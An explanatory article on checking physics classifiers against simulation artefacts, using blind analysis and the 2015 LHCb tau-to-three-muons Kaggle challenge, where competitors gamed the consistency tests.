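# Checking machine-learning classifiers against known physics: what consistency tests in particle physics and astronomy show

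## How physicists train a classifier and why they have to check it

Particle physicists and astronomers often look for something rare among many things that resemble it. They call what they are looking for the signal and everything that resembles it the background. To separate the two, they use a classifier, which is a learned function that takes the measurements of an event and returns a score for how signal-like it is. An event in particle physics is usually one recorded collision, and in astronomy it may be a short stretch of data from a gravitational-wave detector. Physicists judge a classifier by its signal efficiency, the fraction of true signal events it accepts, and by its background rejection, which is one divided by the fraction of background events it wrongly accepts. A classifier that accepts one background event in a hundred has a rejection of 100.

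Physicists train most of these classifiers on simulated events. Because every simulation is an approximation, a classifier can learn the simulation's errors along with the physics. Physicists spend much of their effort checking whether this has happened and whether it matters.

### From a collision to a row of numbers

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the proton accelerator at CERN near Geneva, produces about 40 million collisions a second. For each collision that physicists keep, the raw record is a set of electronic signals from the detector. Software then reconstructs the collision from these signals. *Development of the CMS detector for the CERN LHC Run 3* (2023), which describes one of the LHC's large detectors, defines reconstruction as turning the packed readout into electrons, muons, photons and jets. Physicists use these objects to compute energies, angles, or the mass that a parent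 particle would need to decay into a given pair. The resulting row of numbers, written x, is the classifier's input. A simple classifier may use ten numbers per collision and a modern network several hundred.

A jet is a narrow spray of particles produced by a quark, a gluon or a decaying heavy particle. Quarks and gluons, the constituents of the proton, do not reach the detector on their own. Reuter (2025), in *Monte Carlo Event Generators*, describes jets as bundles of strongly interacting particles picked out by a geometric procedure whose result stays stable when a particle emits another that has very low energy or travels nearly parallel to it. A jet tagger is a classifier that identifies what produced a jet.

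Physicists need labelled examples to train a classifier, but real events have no labels. A signal process and a background process can produce the same particles, so nobody can tell which process occurred in a single collision. The signal may also be a particle that no one has ever observed. In a simulation, the label is known because the physicist chose which process to generate. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, give another reason why simulation is central. A long series of random steps connects a theory to a measurement, and no one can write the probability of the final measurements as a formula. Running the steps in order on a computer is the only practical way to sample from that probability distribution.

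### What the simulator does

The simulator is a chain of programs. The first simulates the collision itself by drawing random outcomes with probabilities given by quantum field theory. In one possible outcome, two gluons merge into a Higgs boson that decays into two photons. Physicists calculate the probabilities as a series and stop after a few terms, so even this first step introduces some error.

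The next step is the particle shower. The quarks and gluons that leave the collision radiate more gluons, which radiate or split in turn, until a typical LHC event may contain up to a hundred particles. According to Reuter, exact calculation reaches its limits at 15 to 20 particles. The shower program instead uses an approximation that works well for low-energy or small-angle radiation, and adds the emissions one at a time.

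At low energies quarks and gluons bind into hadrons, the family of particles that includes protons and pions. No one can calculate this step from first principles, so physicists use models with adjustable parameters that they tune to data. Two rival models dominate. In the string model, used by the program Pythia, a string stretches between separating quarks and breaks, and each break creates a new quark and antiquark. In the cluster model, used by Herwig and Sherpa, neighbouring quarks and gluons group into clusters that then decay. Reuter says the string model has roughly one adjustable parameter per known hadron and has trouble describing the production of baryons, the group of hadrons that includes protons. The generator must then simulate how the unstable hadrons decay, which involves some 200 short-lived states with thousands of possible decays.

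The last stage simulates the detector. A program called Geant4 follows each particle through the material and records where it deposits energy. Digitisation then converts the deposits into the signals that real electronics would give. *Software and computing for Run 3 of the ATLAS experiment* (2024), which documents another large LHC detector, describes these signals as "typically voltages or times on pre-amplifier outputs". Programmers also add pile-up at this step, meaning the other proton collisions that happen at the same moment as the interesting one. *Deep Generative Models for Ultra-High Granularity Particle Physics Detector Simulation* (2024) explains that simulated and real events go through the same processing from this point on.

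Astronomers also simulate their data in a chain of steps. A gravitational-wave simulation starts with two merging objects, then models the shape of the wave and the noise of the instrument. A cosmological simulation starts with small fluctuations in the early universe, then models the growth of galaxies and finally the telescope that observes them.

The stages differ in how far physicists can trust them and how much computing they need. *The Monte Carlo Ecosystem in High-Energy Physics* (2026) locates the greatest freedom to adjust parameters in the event generator, which covers everything before the detector, while the detector simulation takes most of the computing. Grosso and colleagues give 1 to 10 seconds per event for a full Geant4 simulation and 1 to 10 billion events for a thorough analysis. On a single processor, that would take about 30 to 3,000 years. Physicists can therefore do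 only a few complete reruns with different assumptions. The assumptions that most need varying come at the start of the chain, so each change to them means running the detector simulation again.

### What the network learns

The ideal score for an event with measurements x is the likelihood ratio, p(x|signal) / p(x|background), which is the probability of these measurements if the event is signal, divided by their probability if it is background. It is ideal because, when both hypotheses are fully specified, no test accepts more signal than a threshold on this ratio does at the same rate of wrongly accepted background. This result from statistics is called the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

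A neural network arrives at this ratio without anyone writing it down. Nachman (2019), in *A guide for deploying Deep Learning in LHC searches*, gives the derivation, which in its simplest form goes as follows. Take equal numbers of simulated signal and background events. Let s(x) be the density of simulated signal at x, and b(x) the density of simulated background. The network's output f(x) lies between 0 and 1, and training adjusts it to make the average of a penalty as small as possible. The usual penalty, the cross-entropy, is −log f(x) for a signal event and −log(1 − f(x)) for a background event, so a confident mistake is expensive. At any given x the average penalty is proportional to

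−s(x) log f(x) − b(x) log(1 − f(x)).

Setting the derivative with respect to f(x) to zero gives s(x)/f(x) = b(x)/(1 − f(x)), and therefore

f(x) / (1 − f(x)) = s(x) / b(x).

The left side is a simple rescaling of the score, and the right side is a likelihood ratio. The result holds exactly only for a sufficiently flexible network trained on unlimited examples, though good networks come close.

But s and b are the simulator's densities. Suppose in the simulation a pattern of measurements is three times as common in signal as in background. The trained network will score it 0.75. If in nature the pattern is equally common in both, the right score is 0.5, but the network will still return 0.75 because it was not trained on real events.

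A simulation artefact is a feature that simulated events have and real events lack, or the reverse. *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026) points out that when defects in the simulator create differences between signal and background, a network may learn to use those differences, and that the damage can grow with the number of measurements it uses. A physicist who picks three well-understood variables by hand exposes the analysis to fewer of the simulator's defects than a network with three hundred inputs does. Physicists accept the risk because the network can also find real differences that they would have missed.

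### A weak classifier and a wrong answer

A classifier that has learned the wrong ratio can still give a correct measurement. Nachman calls an analysis suboptimal if it makes poor use of the data and biased if its answer is wrong. After training, the network is a fixed function of its inputs, like the formula for the mass of a jet, so its definition has no uncertainty. A difference between nature and the simulation used for training makes the classifier suboptimal, but bias comes from a difference between nature and the simulation used afterwards to predict how many events will pass the selection.

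Suppose 200 events pass the classifier's threshold in a search and physicists expect 100 of them to be background, which leaves 100 signal events. To find how many signal events there were before the selection, they divide 100 by the signal efficiency. If the simulation gives an efficiency of 0.5, they get 100 / 0.5 = 200. But if the true efficiency is 0.4, the correct number is 100 / 0.4 = 250, so the analysis undercounts the signal by a fifth.

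A low efficiency makes the result less precise but does not bias it. With the correct value of 0.4, and counting only the random scatter in the number of selected events (about the square root of 200, or 14), the result is 250 ± 35. A better classifier that kept 60 per cent of the signal at the same background would select 250 events and give 250 ± 26. The biased analysis gives 200 ± 28, which looks more precise than the correct result from the same events. At first the error could be mistaken for chance, since 250 lies within two of the quoted uncertainties. With ten times the data, the biased result becomes 2,000 ± 89 when the true value is 2,500, a difference of more than five uncertainties. More data of the same kind reduces the relative random uncertainty but leaves the result 20 per cent too low. This is characteristic of a systematic uncertainty, which comes from imperfect knowledge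 of the detector or the theory.

The background estimate can be wrong in the same way, and the two errors can cancel. If 120 of the 200 selected events were really background and the true efficiency was 0.4, the correct answer would be 80 / 0.4 = 200, the same result the analysis would report with both numbers wrong.

Physicists correct for this by measuring the efficiency in real events. They use a control sample, which is a set of real events from a known process that contain the same kind of object as the signal and can be identified without the classifier. If 4,000 of 10,000 such events pass the threshold, but 5,000 of 10,000 simulated ones do, the scale factor is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. (Some papers use the inverse.) Multiplying the simulated signal efficiency by this factor gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the search result is then 250 events. A 4 per cent uncertainty in the scale factor would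 contribute 10 events to the uncertainty in that result.

This works only if the classifier makes the same errors on the signal as on the control sample. Grosso and colleagues give the example of a jet tagger whose efficiency depends on pile-up. If that dependence differs between simulation and data, a single fixed correction will be wrong whenever the amount of pile-up changes. They also note that physicists often derive corrections as a function of fewer variables than the classifier uses. A single number, or a table by jet momentum, can correct the average but leave errors that cancel in the control sample and not in the signal. Physicists also often use the same simulation to train a classifier and to predict its efficiency. The predicted efficiency is least reliable for a classifier that relies on an artefact of the simulation, because it selects events by a feature that the simulation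 describes badly.

### What it means for a model to be wrong

Traditionally, physicists plotted each important variable in data and in simulation and checked whether the two histograms agreed. *AI Safety for High Energy Physics* (2019) argued that this may no longer be enough, because a network responds to combinations of many variables and small coordinated shifts can spoil its performance. *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* (2026) tests a trained classifier by shifting the inputs of each event step by step in the direction that most affects the output, while keeping every shift within the measurement uncertainty. The fraction of events whose classification changes is called the "fooling ratio". The method preserves the distribution of each single variable, so the usual histograms would not reveal the shifts. This is a worst case, because the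 shifts are chosen using full knowledge of the network, whereas a real miscalibration is not designed to change the network's output. Still, the test shows that a classifier can behave differently on data than on simulation even when every histogram agrees.

Cruz-Martinez and colleagues place the problem under a general term from statistics, misspecification. A model is a family of probability distributions P_θ, one for each setting θ of its parameters, with Θ the set of all allowed settings. Let P* be the process that really produced the data. The model is misspecified if

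P* ∉ {P_θ : θ ∈ Θ},

that is, if no setting of the parameters makes the model match the process. A wrong parameter value is a lesser fault, because a fit can correct it. In the example above, a model that fixes the efficiency at 0.5 is misspecified, whereas one that lets the efficiency vary, with the control sample to constrain it, has room for the true value of 0.4.

In this definition, P* stands for the whole process, including its hidden variables and causes, and not just the distribution of what the detector measures. A simulator could therefore reproduce every measured distribution through the wrong mechanism and still be misspecified. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues acknowledge that tests on data cannot detect this kind of error, and researchers disagree about how much passing a set of tests proves.

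Their article belongs to a review series called VERaiPHY, for Validation & Evaluation for Robust AI in PHYsics. The series grew out of PHYSTAT, workshops that have brought physicists and statisticians together since 2000. *IRIS-HEP 2026 Statistical Ecosystem Blueprint White Paper* (2026) traces its launch to two PHYSTAT meetings on machine learning in 2024. In the opening article, *VERaiPHY*, Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026) say the series aims to set statistical standards for developing, evaluating and deploying machine learning in fundamental physics. They argue that physicists have built methods that work in daily use faster than they have validated them, and that a classifier that performs well on simulated data may not do so on real data.

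### The kinds of consistency test

A consistency test checks a classifier's behaviour against data, simulation or physical principles whose answer physicists already know. Six kinds are common.

- Agreement with data in a control sample: physicists run the classifier on real and on simulated events of one known process and compare the scores. Scale factors come from this comparison.
- Independence from a chosen variable, often the mass of the candidate particle. Many searches look for a peak in the mass and estimate the background beneath it from the masses on either side, so a classifier that prefers background events of a particular mass can manufacture a peak.
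- Altered simulation: exchanging the string model for the cluster model, say, and seeing how far the efficiency moves.
- Closure and planted signals. In a closure test physicists run the whole method on artificial data with a known answer. They can also add artificial signals to real data and count how many the method recovers.
- Rediscovery of something known, in which a method built to find unknown particles has to find a familiar one that nobody has described to it.
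- Obedience to a physical principle. If an experiment has rotational symmetry, rotating an event should leave its score unchanged, whatever the simulator got right or wrong.

Closure is the most widely used of these tests and the easiest to overrate. In the search above, a physicist would generate artificial data sets with 250 signal events each, pass them through the same selection and fit, and check that the answers centre on 250 with the scatter expected from the error bars. Failing the test reveals a mistake in the method, but passing is little evidence that the simulator is right. A simulation with an efficiency of 0.5 will pass perfectly when it supplies both the artificial data and the correction, and the analysis will still report 200 on real events. A harder version of the test generates the artificial data under different theoretical assumptions from those built into the analysis.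 Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recommend doing this with several sets of assumptions, to learn how large a difference the method can absorb without anyone noticing.

Tests with altered simulations can also miss errors. Two simulators can share a mistake, and the difference between their results is more a conventional estimate of the uncertainty than a measurement of it. Nachman warns in particular against training a network to ignore a single parameter that represents all the uncertainty in hadron formation, because the network may remain sensitive to every other way the model could be wrong.

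### Blind analysis

After every test, the physicist must decide which discrepancies to pursue, which correction to apply and when to stop. Someone who can see the result while making these decisions may stop when it looks right. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* defines a blind analysis as a measurement "performed without looking at the answer", and cites an early example, the physicist Dunnington's measurement of the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. His result depended on an angle that he measured accurately only when the rest of the analysis was complete. In particle physics the practice goes back to Luis Alvarez, who noticed that a group that claimed to have found free quarks had applied several corrections to its data and had chosen which runs to keep. He suggested a blind analysis, and according to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) the group published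 no further results on free quarks.

Physicists today may hide the fitted value, shift it by an unknown amount, or leave out the events most sensitive to it and use simulated ones instead. In a search with a classifier, they train the network, choose the threshold and measure the scale factors before they look at the real events in the signal region. They can look at control samples throughout. Before the final step, unblinding, the collaboration must agree to accept any result without changing any part of the analysis, according to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020). If someone has already tuned the selection on real signal-region data, the collaboration discards those data and uses others.

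Not everyone thinks blinding is worth its drawbacks. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) re-examines historical plots that others had offered as possible signs of experimenters' bias, and finds that the sudden jumps in the measured values coincide with large gains in accuracy, so new techniques could explain the jumps just as well as bias. The article also objects that blinding can severely hamper the search for systematic errors. This objection has some force for classifiers, because an artefact that affects only the most signal-like events lies in the region that nobody may look at. But classifiers also strengthen the case for blinding, because a network has so many settings to adjust. Physicists can still find some of these errors before they unblind by comparing the classifier's scores in data and simulation on control samples close to the signal region, such as events that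 fail just one of its requirements.

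## The LHCb tau-decay challenge of 2015: competitors who passed the tests with unphysical models

LHCb is a detector at the LHC built to study particles that contain charm and bottom quarks. In 2015 its physicists gave outsiders one of their own classification problems, together with two consistency tests that every entry had to pass. The contest, "Flavours of Physics", ran from July to October on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. CERN Courier's *LHCb awards physics prizes for its Kaggle competition* (2016) put the prize money for the three best-ranked solutions at $15,000. The organisers also wanted to find out how well the tests worked, and they learned that a competitor could pass both and reach a perfect score with a classifier that was useless for physics.

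### A decay that nobody has seen

The tau and the muon are both heavier relatives of the electron. The tau is the heavier of the two, with a mass of about 1,777 MeV, nearly twice that of a proton. It often decays into a muon and two neutrinos, but nobody has ever seen one decay into only three muons. In the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, this decay would be impossible if neutrinos had no mass. *Search for τ−→μ−μ+μ− decays at the LHCb experiment with Run 2 data* (LHCb collaboration, 2026) gives the expected branching fraction, the share of taus that decay this way, as around 10⁻⁵⁵ with the small masses neutrinos do have. That is far too rare to detect, so a confirmed signal would mean new physics. Some extensions of the theory predict a branching fraction of 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸, which is close to what experiments can detect.

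The decay has never been observed, so the contest's signal examples had to come from simulation. For background, the organisers used real events from the sidebands, the mass regions where the combined mass of three apparent muons is too far from the tau's for the event to be signal. Baalouch, Poli and colleagues (2019), in *Sim-to-Real Domain Adaptation For High Energy Physics*, counted 67,533 training events, of which 62 per cent were signal.

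Real background has the advantage that it contains no simulation errors. But in this mixture every signal event is simulated and every background event is real, so a network that learns to tell simulation from data will appear to have learned to tell signal from background. The formula from the previous section shows how this happens. Training drives the odds f/(1 − f) towards the ratio of the two training densities, up to a constant, and that ratio splits into two factors:

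s_sim(x) / b_real(x) = [s_real(x) / b_real(x)] × [s_sim(x) / s_real(x)].

Physicists want the network to learn the first factor. The second is the simulator's error on signal events, and a network can reduce its training penalty equally well by learning either. When both classes are simulated, the same detector error often affects both and partly cancels in the ratio, but it cannot cancel here because only the signal is simulated. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin (2020), in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets*, name one badly simulated variable in the contest data, a measure of how muon-like the least convincing of the three tracks is. They acknowledge that a competitor could score highly by picking such variables.

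### The two entry tests

The first test used a control sample of decays in which a Ds meson, a particle containing a charm quark, decays into a pion and a φ meson, and the φ then decays into two muons. Like the signal, this decay leaves three tracks that start from one point, and physicists have plenty of real examples. The organisers supplied 8,205 simulated control decays and 322,942 real events, the latter weighted to subtract background.

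Let F_sim(t) be the fraction of simulated control decays with a score of at most t, and F_real(t) the same fraction for real ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two:

KS = max |F_sim(t) − F_real(t)|.

An entry needed a KS value below 0.09, which is a loose requirement by the standards of a physics measurement. Since 1 − F(t) is the fraction of decays that score above t, KS is the largest difference between simulated and real efficiency at any threshold. If half the simulated control decays pass a threshold, a classifier that meets the requirement may accept from 41 to 59 per cent of the real ones. If the threshold is tightened so that 10 per cent of the simulated decays pass, the real figure could be from 1 to 19 per cent.

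The second test was for dependence on mass. Physicists estimate the background under the tau mass from the sidebands, so a classifier whose acceptance varies with mass can create a false peak. Suppose there are 1,000 background events in a window around the tau mass, 1,000 more in sidebands of the same total width, and no signal. A classifier that accepts 5 per cent of the background at every mass leaves about 50 events in each. If it accepts 5 per cent in the sidebands but 10 per cent in the window, physicists will expect 50 events in the window and find 100. The random scatter on 50 is about 7, so the extra 50 events would look like a clear discovery. A classifier that accepts too little background in the window can also hide a real signal.

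The contest data pushed competitors towards this mistake. All the signal lay at the tau mass, but none of the training background did, because the organisers had removed the background from that region. In nature, background also occurs at the tau mass.

To measure the dependence, the organisers divided events into mass regions and compared the distribution of scores in each region with the distribution for all events. They used a version of the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

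CvM = average over regions of ∫ (F_all − F_region)² dF_all,

and required a value below 0.002. The square root of 0.002 is about 0.045, so the two distributions could typically differ by 4.5 percentage points.

Because this test averages over regions, it can miss a large discrepancy in one of them. With twenty regions, a value of 0.03 in one and almost zero in the rest gives an average of about 0.0015, which passes, although the scores in that one region are off by about 17 percentage points. *“Flavours of Physics” challenge*, the organisers' review of the contest by Likhomanenko, Chrząszcz and colleagues, describes a trick of this kind. Competitors added an input that was 1 for events in a narrow window around the tau mass and 0 elsewhere, then adjusted the window's width. The organisers suggested lowering the threshold or using the worst region instead of the average.

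Entries that passed both tests received a score of up to 1, based on the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random signal event above a random background event. The organisers gave extra weight to the part of the curve with little background, where a rare-decay search gets most of its sensitivity.

### How competitors reached a perfect score

The contest drew 673 teams and 10,124 entries, and the leading teams scored 1.0. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin attribute these scores to a clever way around the checks.

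One ingredient was the mass. The organisers had left it out of the test events, as Wójcik (2015), in *Flavours of Physics*, whose entry finished fourth, points out. But competitors could rebuild it from other variables. A particle of mass m and momentum p that lives for a time t, measured by its own clock, travels a distance d = pct/m, where c is the speed of light. The mass is therefore

m = pct / d,

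and the data contained the lifetime and flight distance, along with enough about the muons to work out the momentum. The energies and momenta of the three muons give a second estimate.

Gaitan (2016), in *Data Doping*, measured the scores this could produce when he ignored the two tests. A former particle physicist, he used XGBoost, a program that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. With the true mass as input, the model's score differed from 1 only in the sixteenth decimal place. Either rebuilt mass alone gave 0.997, and both together gave 0.9998. When he supplied the ingredients and left the program to find the formula, the score was only 0.85. The ingredients are strongly correlated, and the mass affects them by only about one part in 2,500. He raised the score to 0.948 by first transforming the inputs into uncorrelated combinations.

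A model with the rebuilt mass and every badly simulated variable scored almost 1 but failed both tests by a wide margin. Gaitan showed that a competitor could fix this without retraining the model. If p now stands for the model's score for an event, he replaced it with

p′ = 0.99 p⁵⁰⁰⁰ + 0.01 u,

where u is a random number between 0 and 1.

| Gaitan's classifier | Contest score | Mass dependence (limit 0.002) | KS distance (limit 0.09) |
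|---|---|---|---|
| All variables and rebuilt mass | 0.999992 | 0.0848 | 0.2226 |
| The same, after the transformation | 0.999992 | 0.0014 | 0.0088 |
| Data doping (described below) | 0.9893 | 0.0011 | 0.087 |

Raising the scores to the power of 5,000 spreads out the highest ones and pushes the rest close to zero, so a little added noise can scramble the order of all but the top events. A score of 0.9999 becomes 0.61, while 0.99 becomes about 10⁻²². Without the noise, the power would not change either test statistic, because both depend only on the order of the events, which it preserves. For original scores below roughly 0.999, the random term is larger than the other term and makes the order random. Almost all the control decays fall in this range, so the test compares two samples of the same noise. A KS distance of 0.0088 is about what chance would produce between two such samples of this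 size. Most background events are randomly ordered too, which removes the measured dependence on mass. Simulated signal events score high enough to stay above them.

Gaitan called the result "useless for physics" because the classifier still relied on the gap in the background. Likhomanenko and colleagues list the first- and third-placed entries as using the exponential trick.

### Good behaviour on control decays, bad behaviour on the signal

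A machine-learning researcher and a particle physicist found a more general weakness in the control test. Louppe and Head (2016), in *Pitfalls of evaluating a classifier’s performance in high energy physics applications*, point out that the test is informative about signal decays only if the classifier treats control decays in the same way. A classifier that can tell the two kinds apart can use artefacts on one and not on the other. In their three-step recipe, a competitor learns to separate control decays from the rest, trains a second classifier with complete freedom to exploit artefacts, and then gives random scores to anything that looks like a control decay. The first step is easy because the Ds is almost 200 MeV heavier than the tau. Their own entry, submitted outside the competition, led the table for about a month.

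A small example shows how such a classifier would affect a search. Suppose some feature appears in 90 per cent of all simulated events, whatever the decay, and in 20 per cent of all real ones. The classifier accepts a random half of the events that look like control decays. Among the remaining events, it accepts those that have the feature.

- It accepts 90 per cent of the simulated signal and 20 per cent of the real background, which looks like good separation.
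- It accepts 50 per cent of both simulated and real control decays, so the KS distance is zero apart from chance.
- It accepts 20 per cent of the real signal, the same as the background, so on real events it has no power to separate them at all.

Physicists would not see the problem in the scale factor from the control decays, which is 0.50 / 0.50 = 1. They would leave the signal efficiency at 0.90, although the true efficiency is 0.20. Suppose they find no peak and can rule out more than 9 accepted signal events. They would announce that at most 9 / 0.90 = 10 such decays took place in their data, but the correct limit is 9 / 0.20 = 45. If 30 had taken place, they would have wrongly ruled out the true number.

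In *τ → µµµ in LHCb*, Chrząszcz, one of the organisers, described a milder consequence of the contest hack he had in mind. The signal efficiency would stay correct, but fewer control decays would survive the selection, and the search would lose sensitivity. That could be the main harm when a classifier only pushes control decays out of the selected sample. His description does not cover cases like the one above, where the simulated signal efficiency is itself wrong.

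A classifier can exploit the test in this way without anyone intending it. Louppe and Head built an artificial problem with three variables. The first separates simulated from real events, the second signal from background, and the third control decays from the rest. They grew 2,000 random decision trees with at most five end points each, and kept the one with the best area under the ROC curve among those with a KS distance below 0.09. That tree had an area of 0.986 on simulated signal against real background, and a KS distance of 0.058. Because the problem was artificial, they could also test the tree on real signal, where the area was only 0.910. The tree had used the third variable to identify control decays and ignore the first variable for them. It arose by chance, and was selected because it scored well and passed the KS test.

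Louppe and Head concluded in an earlier version of their talk, *Classification with a control channel*, that a physicist learns nothing about a classifier from its passing the test. In the later version they say only that passing does not prove the absence of artefacts, which seems fairer. The test is informative when a classifier cannot separate control decays from signal, because it then cannot treat them differently. Classifiers in the contest could separate them, because the mass was available and there were more than forty variables to choose from.

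The organisers learned of the loophole while the contest was running. They warned competitors on the forum rather than stop the contest, repair the data and start again. They found it hard to define what they wanted in strict mathematical terms. One later suggestion was to compare a classifier's scores on simulated signal with its scores on simulated control decays. Both samples come from the same simulator, so a large difference would show that the classifier treats the two decays differently. In the example above, the test would compare 90 per cent with 50 per cent and expose the trick. A classifier that did not exploit the loophole might also show some difference, because one decay has three muons and the other only two. Likhomanenko and colleagues doubted that anyone could write rules that were impossible to hack.

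### Reweighting the simulation

Louppe and Head proposed correcting the simulation before training. If physicists knew the ratio r(x) = p_real(x) / p_sim(x) for signal events, they could multiply each simulated event's contribution to the penalty by r(x). The weighted simulation would then have the same density as real signal, and the second factor in the formula for the odds would disappear.

They cannot measure r on signal that nobody has observed, so they estimate it on control decays and assume that the same r applies to the signal. One way is to train another classifier to separate real from simulated control decays. By the result in the previous section, its odds are an estimate of r. In the example, an event with the artificial feature gets a weight of 0.20 / 0.90, or about 0.22, and an event without it gets 0.80 / 0.10 = 8. After weighting, the feature appears in 20 per cent of the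 simulated signal, as in the real background, so using it no longer helps a network separate the two.

Each simulated event without the feature now counts as eight, so a few events can dominate the training. Weighting also cannot correct the simulation where it produces no events. The method assumes that the simulation has the same errors for both decays. This is more plausible for track quality than for the identification of the third muon, because the control decay has a pion in its place.

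### The two physics prizes

The organisers had expected competitors to look for ways around the tests and set aside a separate prize for the model most useful to LHCb. After examining the top 20 solutions, they awarded two such prizes of $2,000 each, to Gaitan and Alexander Rakhlin. *Physics Prize Flavours of Physics Challange* (Chrząszcz, 2015) lists simplicity, computing needs and robustness when training data are scarce among the criteria.

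Gaitan's method was data doping, which he named after the practice of adding impurities to a semiconductor. He took a few thousand simulated control decays, labelled them as background and added them to the training data. A network that gives a high score to anything simulated now pays a penalty for these events. In terms of densities, the training odds become proportional to

s_sim(x) / [b_real(x) + w c_sim(x)],

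where c_sim is the density of simulated control decays and w depends on how many he adds. Where an artefact makes simulated events too common, the numerator and the new term in the denominator both grow.

This fails if the network can distinguish control decays from signal, because c_sim is then close to zero wherever the signal lies, and the network can learn to reject control decays while still exploiting artefacts everywhere else. Gaitan left out the reconstructed mass and the variables from which a model could easily recover it, which removed the simplest way of distinguishing the two. He also hypothesised that the two decays share the same simulation defects.

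Gaitan varied the number of added events and the number of trees, and settled on 3,960 events. His score fell to 0.9893, with a KS distance of 0.087, just under the limit of 0.09. That distance is ten times larger than the one for his useless classifier, so a physicist who ranked the two by the control test alone would choose the wrong one. Because Gaitan tuned the doping until the model passed, the result is weaker evidence than the same distance would be on a control sample he had not used. He judged the classifier "Probably good for physics".

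Rakhlin began with a strong model, an average of 20 neural networks with access to all the variables. He fed its output and the original variables into a second network, which he trained to copy the first model. He then adjusted the second network's weights to satisfy the tests. Ordinary training follows the slope of the penalty, but the contest score and the two test statistics have no usable slope, so he used Powell's method, which searches by trying values along one direction at a time. He used it to optimise a combination of the contest score, the KS distance and the mass dependence. The final model passed, and its performance on the signal dropped only in the third decimal place.

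There is reason to doubt that the second network learned better physics. The contest measured performance on simulated signal, where exploiting an artefact raises the score. If the first model had relied heavily on artefacts and the second had stopped using them, the score should have fallen noticeably. When Baalouch and colleagues later used an adversarial network on the same data to reduce the KS distance from 0.19 to 0.06, accuracy on simulation fell from 88.1 to 84.0 per cent. The second network's score fell only in the third decimal place, as one would expect if it had changed its behaviour mainly on control decays, and it had all the variables it needed to recognise them. Alternatively, the artefacts may have contributed little to the first model's score. Rakhlin's method lets a user limit how far the second network moves from the first, but this keeps the first model's faults along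 with its strengths.

The prize committee was more hopeful. Chrząszcz praised the method for dealing with small samples, imperfect simulation and the transfer of information from control decays to the signal, which are common problems in rare-decay searches. Settling the matter would require testing the model on a control decay that was not used in the tuning.

### Training a classifier to ignore the mass

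Several of the organisers' suggestions for the mass problem also put a test into the training. One was to add the CvM statistic to the penalty. Physicists have since developed a family of such methods, called decorrelation. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a chapter in the Particle Data Group's standard reference work, describe an adversarial version that uses two networks. The first, f, classifies events. The second, the adversary, sees only the classifier's score and tries to guess a quantity ν that the score should not reveal. This can be the mass, or an uncertain setting of the simulator. Its guess is a probability distribution q(ν | f(x)), and its average penalty is

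L_r = average of −log q(ν | f(x)).

Training adjusts the adversary to make L_r small, and adjusts the classifier to minimise

L_f − λ L_r,

where L_f is the usual classification penalty and λ sets the balance between the two. The classifier does best when it separates signal from background while leaving the adversary to guess blindly. Statisticians call a quantity pivotal if its distribution does not depend on the unknown parameter, and physicists therefore speak of training a classifier to be a pivot.

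If two mass regions are equally common and the score carries no information about the region, the adversary can do no better than give each a probability of one half, so L_r = log 2 = 0.69. If the adversary can use the score to identify the region correctly 90 per cent of the time, L_r falls to 0.33. With λ = 1, training favours removing that information as long as doing so raises the classifier's own penalty by less than 0.37. With λ = 0.1, the limit is 0.037, and the classifier may keep some of the dependence.

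Adversarial training can be hard to run because each network's task changes as the other improves. An alternative replaces the adversary with distance correlation, a statistic that physicists can compute directly from a sample and that is zero only when two quantities are independent. A search may not need full independence, though. If a classifier's acceptance rises steadily with mass, physicists can still predict the background in the middle from the sidebands on either side, and no false peak appears. Duarte and colleagues mention a method called moment decomposition for cases where a weaker condition is enough. The contest's CvM test penalized this kind of harmless slope, yet could miss a dangerous bump in a narrow region.

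Decorrelation usually reduces the dependence without eliminating it, so physicists still have to measure what is left. Duarte and colleagues also share Nachman's worry that training can make a classifier give the same answer for two theoretical calculations even though the true uncertainty remains much larger.

### How LHCb searches for the decay

*Search for the lepton flavour violating decay τ−→μ−μ+μ−* (2015) reports LHCb's own search, published just before the contest, with data from 2011 and 2012. The physicists trained their main classifier on simulated signal and simulated background, rather than the contest's mixture of simulated and real events, so that it could not pick out the signal by recognising simulation. The classifier combined nine simpler ones, including four neural networks, and improved the sensitivity by 6 per cent over the best of them. The physicists then calibrated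 its output on real Ds control decays and assigned a 2 per cent uncertainty to the remaining differences. They found no correlation between the output and the mass in the signal or the sidebands. They also used a second classifier to identify muons, which they calibrated on muons from the well-known J/ψ meson.

For the newer search, which appeared in January 2026 and covers data from 2016 to 2018, the physicists went back to training on a mixture of simulated signal and real sideband events, this time with two XGBoost classifiers. They took the background from two narrow mass ranges, 20 to 30 MeV above and below the tau mass. The mass was not among the inputs, so a classifier could exploit the gap between these ranges only by reconstructing the mass to within one or two per cent.

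The physicists corrected the simulation with the same control decay that the contest had used. A program based on decision trees reweighted simulated events to match real Ds decays in their motion and in the number of tracks. This was one of the ideas the organisers had listed in 2015, and the program's author, Alexey Rogozhnikov, had been an organiser himself. Small differences remained in the output of both classifiers, which the physicists corrected using the ratio of real to simulated control decays at each score. When they fitted the mass distribution, they divided events into 15 groups by score and let the slope of the random background vary in each. If the classifiers' output depended smoothly on mass, this would therefore do little harm.

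In both searches, the physicists hid the events around the tau mass until the end of the analysis. In the newer search, they expected 1,444 ± 17 background events in the signal region and found 1,451 events. The current limits on the branching fraction, all at 90 per cent confidence, are as follows.

| Experiment | Data | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 2012 | 38 × 10⁻⁸ |
| LHCb | 2011–2012 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
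| CMS | 2016–2018 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| LHCb | 2016–2018 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Belle II | electron–positron collisions | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |

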